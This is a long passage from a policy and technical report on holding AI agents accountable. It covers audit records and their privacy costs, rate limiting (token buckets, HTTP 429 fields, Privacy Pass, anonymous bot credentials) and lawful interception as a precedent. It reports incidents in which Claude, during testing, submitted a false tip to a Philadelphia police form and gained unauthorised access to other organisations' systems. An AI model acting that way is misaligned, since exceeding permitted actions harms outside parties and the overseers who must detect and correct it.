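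Flanagan confirms that the session took place, but it is unclear how participants answered the chairs' closing questions. If AUDIT took the same 93 days as DAWN to go from session to charter, it could become a working group in February 2027, and it would then have to write the standards.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from July 2026 gives some idea of how much such records would help. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a killing.

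The police learned of this 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found the submission in the site's tip records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases the company had found as minimal.

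This was difficult to attribute because nobody had noticed anything to attribute. It should otherwise have been easy, since Anthropic had made the model, run the agent and set the task, so there was no outside user or chain of companies.

Signed requests could have shortened the delay the most. If Anthropic's test system had signed its requests and the police site had checked signatures, the site could have rejected the form within seconds or automatically notified Anthropic. Both conditions are doubtful. Signing is voluntary, and a company might not bother with it for an internal test. A tip line also has good reasons to accept anonymous messages, including those an agent submits for a frightened witness.

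An operator's log would almost certainly have made no difference. The agent probably ran in a data centre, so it would not appear in any mobile operator's subscriber records. A cloud company's log might have led the police to Anthropic, but they would have had to request it and had no reason to investigate a message in a spam folder.

An audit record would have helped only if someone had read it, and reading is the slow part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for a more serious problem: cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth from January. The company had the evidence of that incident for seven months before discovering it in August, while preparing files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then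 scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged.

A standard action record could speed up such a search, because an entry like "submitted a form to an outside website" is much easier to filter for than a passage in a long transcript. Someone would still have to run the filter regularly, and they would need a rule about whom to tell. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave out both. Their architecture is for reconstructing events afterwards, and they place live enforcement out of scope.

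### What the records reveal about the principal

The information that makes attribution possible also reveals a great deal about users. A shop that receives the suitcase order learns from the delegation chain which agents were involved and whom they acted for. If the traveller's agent visits a pharmacy and an airline as part of the same task, both receive the same trace identifier. If the two businesses compare identifiers, they can tell that the same person needed both.

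Flanagan points out that linked records may also expose the traveller's goals, her constraints and the decisions she was willing to hand over. Flanagan worries that even information exchanged to build trust in an agent could identify its user.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept most of this. They note that the shared identifiers resemble those companies already use to trace requests through their own systems, and that such traces are routinely used to profile accounts. They suggest several ways to reduce the exposure.

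One option is to keep the record's content out of the transparency log. The log would hold only a hash (a short code computed from the record), and whoever made the record would keep it. An auditor who later receives the record can check it against the hash. This works well for long records, but anyone can work out a short, predictable one by hashing every likely answer and comparing the results with the log, so the record should also include random data. The log would still reveal that something happened at a certain time.

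Selective disclosure would also protect the content during the audit. The traveller could show the auditor her price limit and hide the rest of the conversation, and the auditor could still verify the signature on the part he sees. But each side may disclose only what favours it. In a dispute over a €150 limit, the traveller might withhold a later message in which she told the agent not to worry about the price.

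The other suggestions aim to make records harder to link. Each service could receive a different identifier for the same task, so that the pharmacy and the airline would have no shared identifier to compare. When a task leaves a company, an opaque code could replace the names of everyone involved so far, and only that company could translate it back. A participant could also encrypt the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them.

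These measures keep the records with separate parties. They take advantage of the fact that no single organisation sees the whole chain, which Reece describes as an obstacle. They protect fairly well against a curious shop, but much less well against anyone who can compel or hack the company that holds the translation table. For most consumers, that company would be their agent provider, which would often know what they had asked for anyway.

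Deleting records early would limit the damage, but it would also remove the evidence needed for attribution. If every party had erased its records after 30 days, nobody could have reconstructed the Philadelphia tip by the time the police heard of it, and the records of the January intrusion would have been gone months before Anthropic looked for it.

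## Rate limits on agents

A rate limit caps how much one party can send. It takes effect earlier than attribution, which begins after something has gone wrong. A shop can apply a rate limit without knowing whether a client is a person or an agent, as long as it can tell that client from the others.

### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use an algorithm called a token bucket. The bucket holds up to *B* tokens, and the limiter adds *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses up one token, and the limiter refuses any request that arrives when none are left. After *s* seconds without a request, the bucket contains

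tokens = min(B, previous tokens + r × s)

Suppose a hotel's website gives each client a bucket of 10 tokens and adds one every two seconds, so *B* is 10 and *r* is 0.5. An agent with a full bucket sends 14 requests at once to compare rooms. The site accepts ten and refuses four. Six seconds later the bucket contains three tokens, so if the agent resends all four requests, three succeed. Over *T* seconds, the agent can make at most *B* + *rT* requests, or 1,810 in an hour.

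Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) contrasts a person who makes five requests, one every ten seconds, with an agent that could make the same five in one second. A token bucket that allows bursts of five requests would let both through. It only stops clients that keep up a high rate, whether they are people or agents.

What a limit can achieve depends on where it applies:

| Who applies the limit | What they can count | What they can count it against |
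|---|---|---|
| Web service | Requests, logins and orders on its own site | An account, an IP address or a signed provider name |
| Mobile operator | Data and attempts to connect | A subscription or a device |
| Agent provider | Its agents' actions on any site | A user's account |

### Status 429 and the RateLimit fields

A website that refuses a request for exceeding a limit usually replies with the HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which the IETF standardised in 2012. It can add a `Retry-After` field with the time to wait. An agent could avoid the refusal if it knew the limit in advance, but the sites that publish their limits do so in many incompatible formats. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose a common one. After too many searches, an agent might receive this:

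```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 20
RateLimit-Policy: "search";q=100;w=60
RateLimit: "search";r=0;t=20
```

The policy allows 100 requests (`q`) in a window of 60 seconds (`w`). The agent has no requests remaining (`r`) for the next 20 seconds (`t`). The site can also add a partition key, a code that identifies what the quota applies to, such as one user or one app. An agent provider that serves many users could then see whose quota is running out.

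A well-designed agent would slow down on reading these fields, but nothing forces it to. Polli and colleagues call the fields hints and state that they do not prevent clients from making requests. They let each site choose its algorithm and make it solely responsible for enforcing its quota. The IETF's work on rate limits therefore gives the network no part in enforcement, and a proxy should forward a request even if it expects the site to refuse it.

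The fields are not yet a standard. *RateLimit Header Fields for HTTP* (Polli and Martinez, 2020) had proposed an early version by March 2020. In January 2026, *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review* (Pardue, 2026) called the design sound but the document "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems. The IETF working group posted a revision in May, which expires on 24 November. As of July, the steering group had not begun its review.

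### Limits in the mobile network

A mobile operator can cap the bit rate of each data connection and of the device as a whole. When a device exceeds either cap, the network delays or drops packets.

The operator can also keep phones from connecting, which 3GPP calls access barring. A crowded base station broadcasts a probability and a waiting time for each category of connection attempt. Before it tries to connect, the phone draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the broadcast probability, the phone goes ahead. Otherwise, it waits and tries again. At a probability of 0.2, about 80% of attempts have to wait.

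Back-off timers do a similar job in the core network. When the core is overloaded, it rejects a phone's request and sets how long the phone must wait before sending another. 3GPP developed much of this for machines such as smart meters, which may all try to reconnect at the same moment after a power cut. Large numbers of agents on phones could cause similar surges, which these controls might well help to limit.

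A network operator's rate limits do little to restrict what an agent does. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would spoil a high-quality video, but it would still let through about 60 booking requests a second if each took two kilobytes. The operator cannot count the bookings, because encryption hides them and many requests can share one connection. The limits also apply to the whole subscription or device, so slowing a phone because of its agent would slow its owner's calls and maps too.

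5G has a partial exception. An operator can define a barring category for a particular app and have phones apply it, so the operator could hold back a known agent app during congestion. But this would only delay the app's attempts to connect, and an agent working through the phone's ordinary browser would fall under the browser's category.

### Net neutrality

Even if an operator could recognise agent traffic, the law might forbid treating it differently. The European Union's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 requires Internet access providers to treat all traffic equally, regardless of sender, content, application or device. An operator may manage categories of traffic differently only if their technical needs are objectively different, and not for commercial reasons. An agent's booking has the same technical needs as a person's, so an operator would struggle to justify slowing only the agent's.

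The regulation permits stricter measures to comply with another law, protect the network's security, or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion. An operator could therefore cut off a phone flooding the network, whether or not an agent was responsible. It could also sell a subscription with a speed cap that applied equally to every app. A permanent limit for agents alone would probably need legislation.

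The same rules limit the premium services that 3GPP wants to offer registered agents. In the EU, an operator may sell a connection with optimised quality alongside ordinary Internet access only if the service needs that quality and ordinary users do not suffer. A guaranteed connection for remote surgery might qualify more easily than faster web browsing for an agent.

American operators have more freedom. A federal appeals court struck down the national net-neutrality rules in January 2025, although some states, including California, have their own. None of these laws stops a hotel's website from refusing agents, because they apply to companies that provide Internet access.

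### Limits set by the agent provider

The agent provider can count the actions that matter. It could allow each user three purchases a day across all shops, or make an agent stop and ask the user after sending 20 messages. No single shop could apply the purchase limit, because each sees only its own orders.

Organisations already rate-limit their use of AI to control costs. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a Cloudflare gateway that handles all of an organisation's requests to AI models. It identifies and logs the employee making each request, and applies rate limits to stop runaway usage "before it hits the invoice". Limiting model calls would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but a single call can still lead to a very expensive purchase.

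A provider's rate limit also works only if the provider enforces it. A fraudster who runs an open-source agent on his own server can leave the limit out.

### One party with many identities

Every rate limit applies to a unit such as an account, and anyone who can obtain more of those units can exceed the limit. A party with *n* identities can make n(B + rT) requests. Under the hotel's limit of 1,810 requests an hour, someone with 1,000 accounts could make 1.81 million.

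Accounts are often easy to create in bulk. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that disposable email services let attackers create thousands of seemingly unique accounts. Attackers can also keep switching IP addresses. Identifiers that come with a mobile subscription would be harder to multiply, because each additional one could require another SIM.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a "rate limit trilemma", in which access to the web can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Today's web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a client that a site has blocked can return under a new account with its reputation undamaged. Requiring everyone to log in makes clients accountable but removes their anonymity.

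### Many people behind one agent

The opposite problem arises when many people share the identifier a site uses to count requests. In Cloudflare's example, a site allows each client 10 requests a second, but allows 100 for an address it believes several people share. If 50 people use that address at once, each gets two requests a second, while an attacker using it alone gets all 100.

Rate limits are harder to apply to individual users when their agents run in data centres, because thousands of users may share a few addresses and identical software, and a Web Bot Auth signature usually names only their provider. If a hotel's website allows the provider 60 requests a minute and one customer uses them all to copy the hotel's prices, every other traveller using that agent receives a 429 (Too Many Requests) error.

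Cloudflare's *Verified bots* calls such services "intermediaries" and notes that a site may trust the company operating one without trusting everyone who uses it. In November 2026, Cloudflare promoted a "Hashed User ID" to tell those users apart. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), the ID lets a site act against one abusive user without shutting out others who use the same agent.

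This appears to be the identifier that Lee describes. When someone logs in to a site that uses the feature, Cloudflare computes a hash of the username. The same username gives the same hash on that site but a different one on other sites, so two sites cannot match their customers by comparing hashes. The site can tell Cloudflare to block or challenge that user's requests, whichever IP address they come from. Lee adds that Cloudflare does not log or store the username itself.

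The hashed identifier solves the shared-agent problem only for people who log in. A traveller without an account has no username to hash when their agent looks at rooms. The identifier also doesn't help with people who have many accounts, because each account gets its own code. Cloudflare sells separate checks for disposable email addresses to deal with that problem at sign-up.

### Privacy Pass: a limit without a name

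Cryptography offers a way to limit people who have not logged in to the site. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, lets a client show that it is within its allowance without revealing who it is. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* suggests that AI companies could use it for their agents' users:

1. The traveller logs in to her agent provider, which checks that she has not used up her allowance of, say, 100 tokens an hour.
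2. Her agent generates a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, the organisation that signs tokens.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number. The agent then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The agent attaches the number and its signature to a request. The hotel checks the signature and makes sure it has not seen that number before.

The third step relies on a blind signature. In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature method, the issuer has a public exponent *e* and a private exponent *d* that undo each other. The agent encodes its number as *m*, picks a random factor *k* and sends m × kᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power *d*:

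(m × kᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × k

The agent divides by *k* to get mᵈ, the issuer's signature on *m*. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large fixed number.) Because *k* is random and secret, the issuer cannot recognise *m* when it appears at the hotel, even if the hotel and the issuer compare records.

Cloudflare already handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Apple introduced its own version in 2022, and Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, credits it with showing that rate limits work for websites. But Mozilla objects that Apple gives tokens only to devices whose manufacturer vouches for them and controls what software they may run, so someone who builds her own computer could not get any.

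Basic Privacy Pass is a poor fit for agents in other ways. A token is good for one request at one site, so a busy agent needs many tokens, and issuing each one takes about half a kilobyte of traffic. This restriction also makes it hard to give an agent 100 requests at every hotel site it visits. A site that detects an attack cannot cancel the attacker's remaining tokens.

The IETF's Privacy Pass group is considering two designs that address these problems. With Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials (ARC), a client obtains one credential and can derive up to a fixed number of tokens from it for each site. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential contains a hidden counter, and the site issues a replacement with a lower count after each request. ACT gives the site more control, but an agent must wait for each replacement before sending its next request, whereas ARC lets it send several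 at once.

In Cloudflare's proposal, the agent provider decides how many tokens each user gets, and an issuer can stop serving a provider that gives users too many. But if the issuer cannot see the users, it may not be able to tell whether a provider has inflated its user count.

### Anonymous bot authentication

Eric Rescorla and Richard Barnes apply the same idea to bots in general in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, the rival to signed requests in the IETF working group on Web Bot Auth. Their July 2026 version works as follows:

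1. The company running an agent registers with an "anchor", an organisation with a published policy. The anchor might check that the company legally exists or charge it $100. It then gives the agent a signed endorsement.
2. On the agent's first visit to a hotel's site, it proves to a "moderator", which the hotel or a partner runs, that it holds a valid endorsement. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
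3. The proof includes a code tied to the endorsement, the moderator and the current time window. If the agent tries to register twice in the same window, the code is the same and the moderator refuses.
4. The moderator gives the agent a credential with a usage limit, such as 1,000 requests.
5. The agent uses up this allowance as it makes requests. The hotel knows which anchor approved the agent, but not which agent it is or whether two requests came from the same one.

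A site can therefore limit each bot individually and set different limits for different anchors. However, it cannot keep a list of bots to allow or block, or audit what any one of them did. Rescorla and Barnes state that controls that depend on identifying the abuser are incompatible with anonymous authentication. If an agent misbehaves, a site using ACT could presumably withhold its next credential, but would not recognise it in the next time window. The site could also reject the anchor, but this would shut out every other agent the anchor had approved.

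The design only partly protects Gillmor's example, the *Consumer Reports* price-checking bot. A shop could not tell it apart from other bots with the same anchor. But the design lets sites show bots different content from people, so a shop could still defeat the test by showing every bot a special price.

A bot can still get around the limits by obtaining several credentials, which the IETF draft warns is possible if registration is cheap and the checks are weak. At $100 per registration and 1,000 requests a day, a company that wanted a million requests a day from one site would need 1,000 registrations, costing $100,000, and would have to hide from the anchor that they were all for the same company. That would deter many scrapers, but also a student with a research project. Clients that visit different sites can also pool their credentials and use each other's allowances.

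This work is at an early stage. The draft warns that it has not yet had significant security analysis, and Rescorla and Barnes replaced much of the underlying cryptography between April and July. They also note that the new components may not yet support using one endorsement at several sites, which the design requires.

### What a cap can hold back

Rate limits are best at protecting services from overload. A site built for 100 requests a second that receives 200 has to drop half of them. If it can tell clients apart, it can slow the heaviest users first and leave most visitors alone, rather than having to drop requests at random. This also works on agents whose owners mean no harm, such as one that keeps reloading a page because it has misinterpreted an error message.

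A rate limit can also slow down harm that depends on volume. Suppose a messaging service allows each account 20 messages an hour, and a fraudster wants his agent to send 10,000. This would take about three weeks with one account, giving the service time to notice, but only five hours with 100 accounts.

The benefit of a rate limit therefore depends on how quickly someone responds. If *T* is the time before anyone intervenes, the agent can do at most n(B + rT) by then. In the 81 days before the Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip, even a limit of one form an hour would have allowed more than 1,900 forms.

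No usable rate limit would have stopped the false tip, because there was only one. Such a limit wouldn't stop an agent from ordering the wrong suitcase, leaking a confidential file or deleting a database with a single command either. An attacker who knows the limit can also stay below it.

Limiting something closer to the harm, such as money spent, would help with some of these cases. A spending cap of €150 would have stopped the purchase of the €240 suitcase on the first attempt, whereas a cap on requests would not. The RateLimit draft so far defines units for requests, simultaneous requests and bytes of content. New units can be added if someone publishes a specification and an expert approves it, so the IETF could add purchases or euros without redesigning the fields. The shop or the agent provider would still have to do the counting.

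## Lawful interception as a precedent

Lawful interception, the legally ordered copying of a target's communications for the authorities, is the closest existing model for a mandatory control on agents. Governments made it compulsory for operators, and standards bodies designed it into network equipment. By contrast, companies can decline to build signatures, agent registers and rate limits.

### CALEA and the J-Standard

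Police could tap an old copper telephone line without much help from the people who designed the network. Mobile phones and features such as call forwarding made this harder. The FBI gave Congress 183 examples of authorised wiretaps and number traces that technology had obstructed, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2000). Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994.

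CALEA applies to telecommunications carriers. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier that receives a court order or other lawful authorisation must be able to:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, leaving out everyone else's;
- isolate "call-identifying information", such as the numbers the subscriber dials;
- deliver both in a form that the government can transmit to its own premises;
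- do this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's privacy and keeping the interception secret.

The Act also bars the police from dictating the design of a carrier's equipment or prohibiting a service because it is hard to tap. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the key. Congress exempted "information services", which at the time included email and Internet access.

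CALEA left industry to turn these broad duties into a technical design and offered a safe harbour as an incentive. Under the U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* and the sections that follow it, a carrier complies with the law if it follows a publicly available standard from an industry association or standards body. Carriers had good reason to want such a standard, because the duty applies even if none exists and a carrier that fails to meet it risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day.

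The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an American standards body, published an interception standard called J-STD-025, or the J-Standard, in December 1997, after two years of proceedings in a subcommittee and long negotiations with the FBI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, then complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. It wanted to remove two provisions, including one that made carriers report which antenna a mobile phone was using at the start and end of a call. The FBI and the Justice Department also complained to the FCC, because they wanted nine more capabilities, which became known as the "punch list". The FCC (1999) kept the whole standard and added six of the nine capabilities, two of them only in part.

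Industry associations and privacy groups challenged the decision in the D.C. Circuit, which in August 2000 struck down the four capabilities that the FCC had added in full. One would have made carriers collect every digit a caller pressed after the call connected. Some of those digits are phone numbers, but others are bank account or prescription numbers, and the police could have received them all under an order that is much easier to get than a wiretap warrant. When the judges asked how the FCC had dealt with privacy, its lawyer mentioned "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The court also found that the FCC had not justified the cost. By the estimate the FCC had used, the punch list would add $414 million to the $916 million cost of the original standard.

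The ruling delayed the four capabilities by less than two years. In April 2002, the FCC (2002) again found that CALEA authorised them, and told carriers to provide them by 30 June.

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and to Internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, because they had replaced much of the local telephone service (FCC, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats*, 2025). The FCC (2006) reported that standards bodies were by then working with the police on technical requirements for broadband.

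A standards body that agrees to design a function for the state should therefore expect requests for more. But writing the standard also gave industry some protection. The court noted that Congress had given industry "the first crack" at the job, so the FCC had to show what was wrong with the J-Standard before changing it.

### One interception order in a 5G network

European governments made similar demands in January 1995, when the EU's member states agreed on a list of what police needed from operators. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) wrote specifications for delivering intercepted communications. ETSI is one of the seven organisations behind 3GPP, which has its own interception group. Companies and agencies bring national legal requirements to that group. One of the group's papers, TIA's *Requirements of CALEA* (2002), quotes the Act's definitions and comments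 on them.

The group's three main specifications for 5G follow 3GPP's usual stages. TS 33.126 lists the requirements, TS 33.127 sets out the architecture and TS 33.128 defines the messages.

Suppose a judge allows the police to intercept a fraud suspect's mobile communications for 30 days:

1. The police send the operator an order with the suspect's phone number, the dates and the kinds of information they may receive.
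2. An authorised employee checks the order and enters it in the operator's administration function, which controls all interception in the network. American law requires an employee to take part in each activation.
3. The administration function sends the suspect's identifier to "points of interception". These are pieces of software inside the parts of the core network that register phones, set up data connections and forward packets.
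4. When the suspect's phone connects, these points record events such as the time, the cell and the IP address. If the order covers content, another point copies every packet to and from the phone.
5. A mediation function collects the records and copies, leaves out anything the order doesn't cover, adds the order's reference number and sends the result to the police in a standard format.
6. After 30 days, the administration function removes the suspect's identifier and the copying stops.

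Records and content travel to the police over separate channels because many orders cover only the records. In the United States, a judge must find probable cause to issue a wiretap warrant, but an officer seeking an order for dialled numbers alone only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation.

The suspect cannot opt out of interception, because the network recognises him by the SIM he needs to connect. Concealing his permanent identity on the radio link does not prevent interception either. If he is roaming, his home operator gives that identity to the visited network after authentication, partly so that the visited network can carry out interception orders.

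With a wiretap, the police learn no more than the operator could, so they could not tell whether a suspect had booked a hotel himself or his AI agent had booked it.

### The IETF's refusal

In 1999, an IETF working group was designing a way for the parts of a distributed phone switch to communicate, and some participants suggested adding interception features. The IETF had never standardised any, so its leaders set up a mailing list called Raven to discuss whether it should. Their October message, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, asked whether leaving the job to another body would weaken the IETF's control over its own standards, and whether the IETF might make such features more secure and easier to audit.

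Nearly 500 people joined the list, and about a tenth of them posted. ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, a collection of documents about the IETF, quotes a *Wired* report that the decision took four months and thousands of messages. At a meeting in Washington, 29 people spoke. Few strongly supported the features and many opposed them, though much of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

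In May 2000, the IETF (2000) published its answer as RFC 2804. It would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing its standards. It gave several reasons:

- Interception laws differ between countries, and IETF protocols operate in all of them. A body that serves a single jurisdiction is better suited to the task.
- A wiretap function makes a protocol more complex, and complexity tends to create security flaws. The function itself also needs protection from intruders.
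- Existing network features already allow extensive wiretapping of unencrypted traffic. If the two ends encrypt their communication, the IETF knew of no engineering solution that would allow it.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is moral, but it observed that people tend to use an effective tool for purposes its designers never intended.

The IETF's refusal did not keep interception out of Internet equipment. RFC 2804 encouraged engineers to publish their interception designs so that others could review them, and in October 2004 three Cisco engineers published theirs as RFC 3924. *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005) lists RFC 3924 as informational, meaning that it isn't a standard. RFC 3924's lead author, Fred Baker, had chaired the IETF when it adopted RFC 2804. The IETF's steering group attached a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for an explanation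 of why such designs are specific to one vendor.

The IETF went further in May 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. RFC 7258, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, classifies pervasive monitoring as an attack that protocol designers should counter where possible. The term covers the widespread, often secret collection of communications or data about them. The classification applies to monitoring by criminals, companies and governments, because designers can't make a protocol that blocks only monitoring done with bad motives. Encrypted Client Hello is one of the protocols that followed.

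Other standards bodies have sometimes provided functions that the IETF refused to support. TLS 1.3 dropped a key exchange method that companies had used to decrypt traffic inside their own data centres. In 2018, ETSI published a variant that made such decryption possible again, but browsers did not adopt it. The IETF can keep a function out of the protocols that every browser and web server uses, even though it can't stop anyone from building it.

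### Athens and Salt Typhoon

The IETF had warned that someone would eventually exploit a wiretap function, and about four years later intruders did so on Vodafone's Greek network. From the summer of 2004 until March 2005, they tapped more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007.

Vodafone's Ericsson switches contained interception software that had arrived with an upgrade. Vodafone had not bought the management system that would have let staff enter orders and see which taps were active. The intruders added their own software to the switches. It turned on the dormant function, sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones, and hid itself from Vodafone's staff. Ericsson discovered the intruders' software only while investigating why some text messages had failed to arrive. Vodafone then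 removed it before investigators could trace the intruders, who have never been publicly identified with certainty.

The intruders got into the switches by other means, but the interception function saved them from having to build a wiretap themselves. Its standard safeguards, such as having an employee check each order, failed because the intruders bypassed the system that applied them.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government links to China, carried out a much larger operation. In September 2024, the press revealed that the group had broken into American telecoms companies. According to the FCC, it breached at least eight of them in a campaign that affected dozens of countries. In November 2024, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly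 in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the police were watching.

Removing the interception systems would have left less for the hackers to find, but it would not have kept them out, because they got in through publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

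American regulators have since changed course. In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their whole networks against unlawful interception. It named basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring multifactor authentication and fixing known flaws. Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider.

In November 2025, under new leadership, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw the ruling. The majority argued that the relevant section of CALEA covers only interceptions carried out within a carrier's "switching premises", and that the earlier commission should have gone through the normal rulemaking process. In place of the ruling, the majority relied on carriers' voluntary commitments to fix flaws faster, tighten access controls and share information. Commissioner Anna M. Gomez dissented, arguing that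 the attack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses (Gomez, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*).

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (July 2026) that the withdrawal was itself a rule, so the FCC should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had not done so. GAO's decision does not reinstate the 2025 ruling.

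Congress has also considered a voluntary approach. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a September bill under which government and industry would write best practices within 18 months, and carriers could choose to seek certification from outside assessors. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill on 18 November, but *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats boycotted the session. Democrats take control of the committee in January, so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

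American carriers are therefore legally required to maintain an interception function, while much of the security around it depends on voluntary measures. A legislature that required operators to keep a register of agents could easily create the same imbalance. The register would show which subscribers use which agents and what those agents may do, and someone who broke into it might be able to disconnect the agents. Web Bot Auth carries less of this risk because a provider's directory contains only public keys. Someone who stole a private key could impersonate the provider's agents, but the key would not reveal who uses them.

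### Which agent controls would count as wiretapping

RFC 2804 leaves room for some agent controls. The IETF defines wiretapping as delivering information to a third party when neither the sender nor the recipient knows, the sender would normally expect confidentiality, and the third party is deliberately targeting the sender or the recipient. The definition applies whether or not the wiretap is legal. The table applies it to the controls from earlier sections.

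| Control | Wiretapping under RFC 2804? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent signs its request to a hotel | No | The agent's software adds the signature for the hotel to read |
| A shop shows an auditor its record of an order | No | The shop received the order and knows that it is sharing it |
| An operator secretly gives police its log of a suspect's connections | Yes | The IETF counts call tracing from accounting logs |
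| An operator scans all traffic, picks out suspected agents and secretly reports them | Yes | The IETF counts general monitoring followed by filtering for a smaller group |

The IETF's policy therefore allows agents to identify themselves openly and allows audit records like those Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. It discourages covert detection of agents inside the network, as does RFC 7258 if the monitoring is widespread. The IETF would have to judge the privacy risks of an open identifier separately.

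### Mandate, carriers, targets and demand

Lawful interception had a legal mandate from the start. The United States and the EU have no equivalent law requiring agents to identify themselves to networks or websites. A standards body that specified an agent identifier today could not offer companies a safe harbour, because companies have no legal duty to identify their agents. This makes wide deployment of the identifier much less likely.

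The lack of a mandate also leaves users with less protection. CALEA requires a court order or other lawful authorisation for interception, and the FCC must consider privacy and cost when it sets technical requirements. A court struck down the punch-list items in 2000 partly because the FCC had not done this. If websites turned away agents that lacked an identifier, the identifier would become compulsory in practice, but a user whose agent they wrongly blocked would have no comparable statute to rely on.

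Interception also works because carriers are easy to regulate. They own fixed equipment, regulators know who they are, and courts can fine them. The same is true of a mobile operator that registers agents, but anyone can run an open-source agent on a rented server without a licence. A law covering only the largest agent providers would miss many of the agents whose owners want to avoid control. Requiring everyone who runs an agent to hold a licence would catch some of these agents, but it would burden students and small companies and do little about servers abroad.

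The most important difference is probably in who is targeted. An interception order identifies the target before the network does anything. American judges approve roughly two thousand criminal wiretaps a year, few enough for employees to check each one. A general agent control has to mark everyone's agents or search everyone's traffic for them. An open identifier reveals much less about each person than a recording of their calls, but it affects far more people, almost none of whom are suspected of anything. The identifier also works only if the agent cooperates, whereas a wiretap doesn't need the suspect's cooperation.

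The comparison fits better once someone has identified the agent causing harm. Suppose an agent registered with a mobile operator is sending thousands of fraudulent messages. A court could order the operator to suspend it, and the operator could handle the order much as it handles one for a wiretap, with an employee checking the order and a date on which the suspension ends. The operator could also tell the subscriber about the suspension, which would make abuse easier to notice than it was in Athens.

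Finally, governments have pushed less for agent controls than they did for interception. The FBI collected examples for Congress, negotiated with TIA and then asked the FCC for more. Most of the demand for agent controls comes from companies: websites that want to manage automated visitors, agent providers that want access to those sites, and operators that hope to sell services. Some governments have backed the ITU's focus group on agent identity, but without stronger government demand, an agent identifier in mobile networks is likely to remain optional for operators.

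Strong government demand would make deployment more likely but could change what the identifier is for. Police would find a register that links agents to subscribers useful in ordinary investigations, even if 3GPP had designed it to provide services or prevent harm. In the United States, police might not need a new law to get access to the register. CALEA's definition of call-identifying information includes signalling that identifies the origin of a communication, and in 2000 a federal appeals court accepted that this could cover the location of the antenna tower a phone connects to. An identifier that an agent sends to the core network in a signalling message could plausibly qualify too.

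## Why some identification standards are obeyed and others ignored

CALEA gave carriers a legal incentive to follow an interception standard. Most standards for identifying a caller, a crawler or an agent began without a legal incentive, but companies obey some of them and ignore others.

A standard is published when a standards body issues the text, deployed when companies build it into equipment and software that people use, and binding when a company that ignores it suffers a consequence it cares about. Websites used robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should avoid, for 28 years before the IETF published it as a standard in 2022, and for most crawlers it still isn't binding. The IETF published its method for signing phone calls in 2018, but companies deployed it widely only after American law required it.

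A standard can become binding by several routes:

| Route | Example | What a company risks by ignoring the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A law that cites it | American rules require phone companies to follow three call-signing standards | Fines |
| A licence or similar condition | Internet phone companies must certify that they follow robocall rules to get phone numbers directly | Its supply of numbers |
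| Procurement | American federal agencies generally have to buy network equipment that supports IPv6, the newer form of Internet address | Government contracts |
| Certification | Many mobile operators want phones to pass an industry test programme | Sales through those operators |
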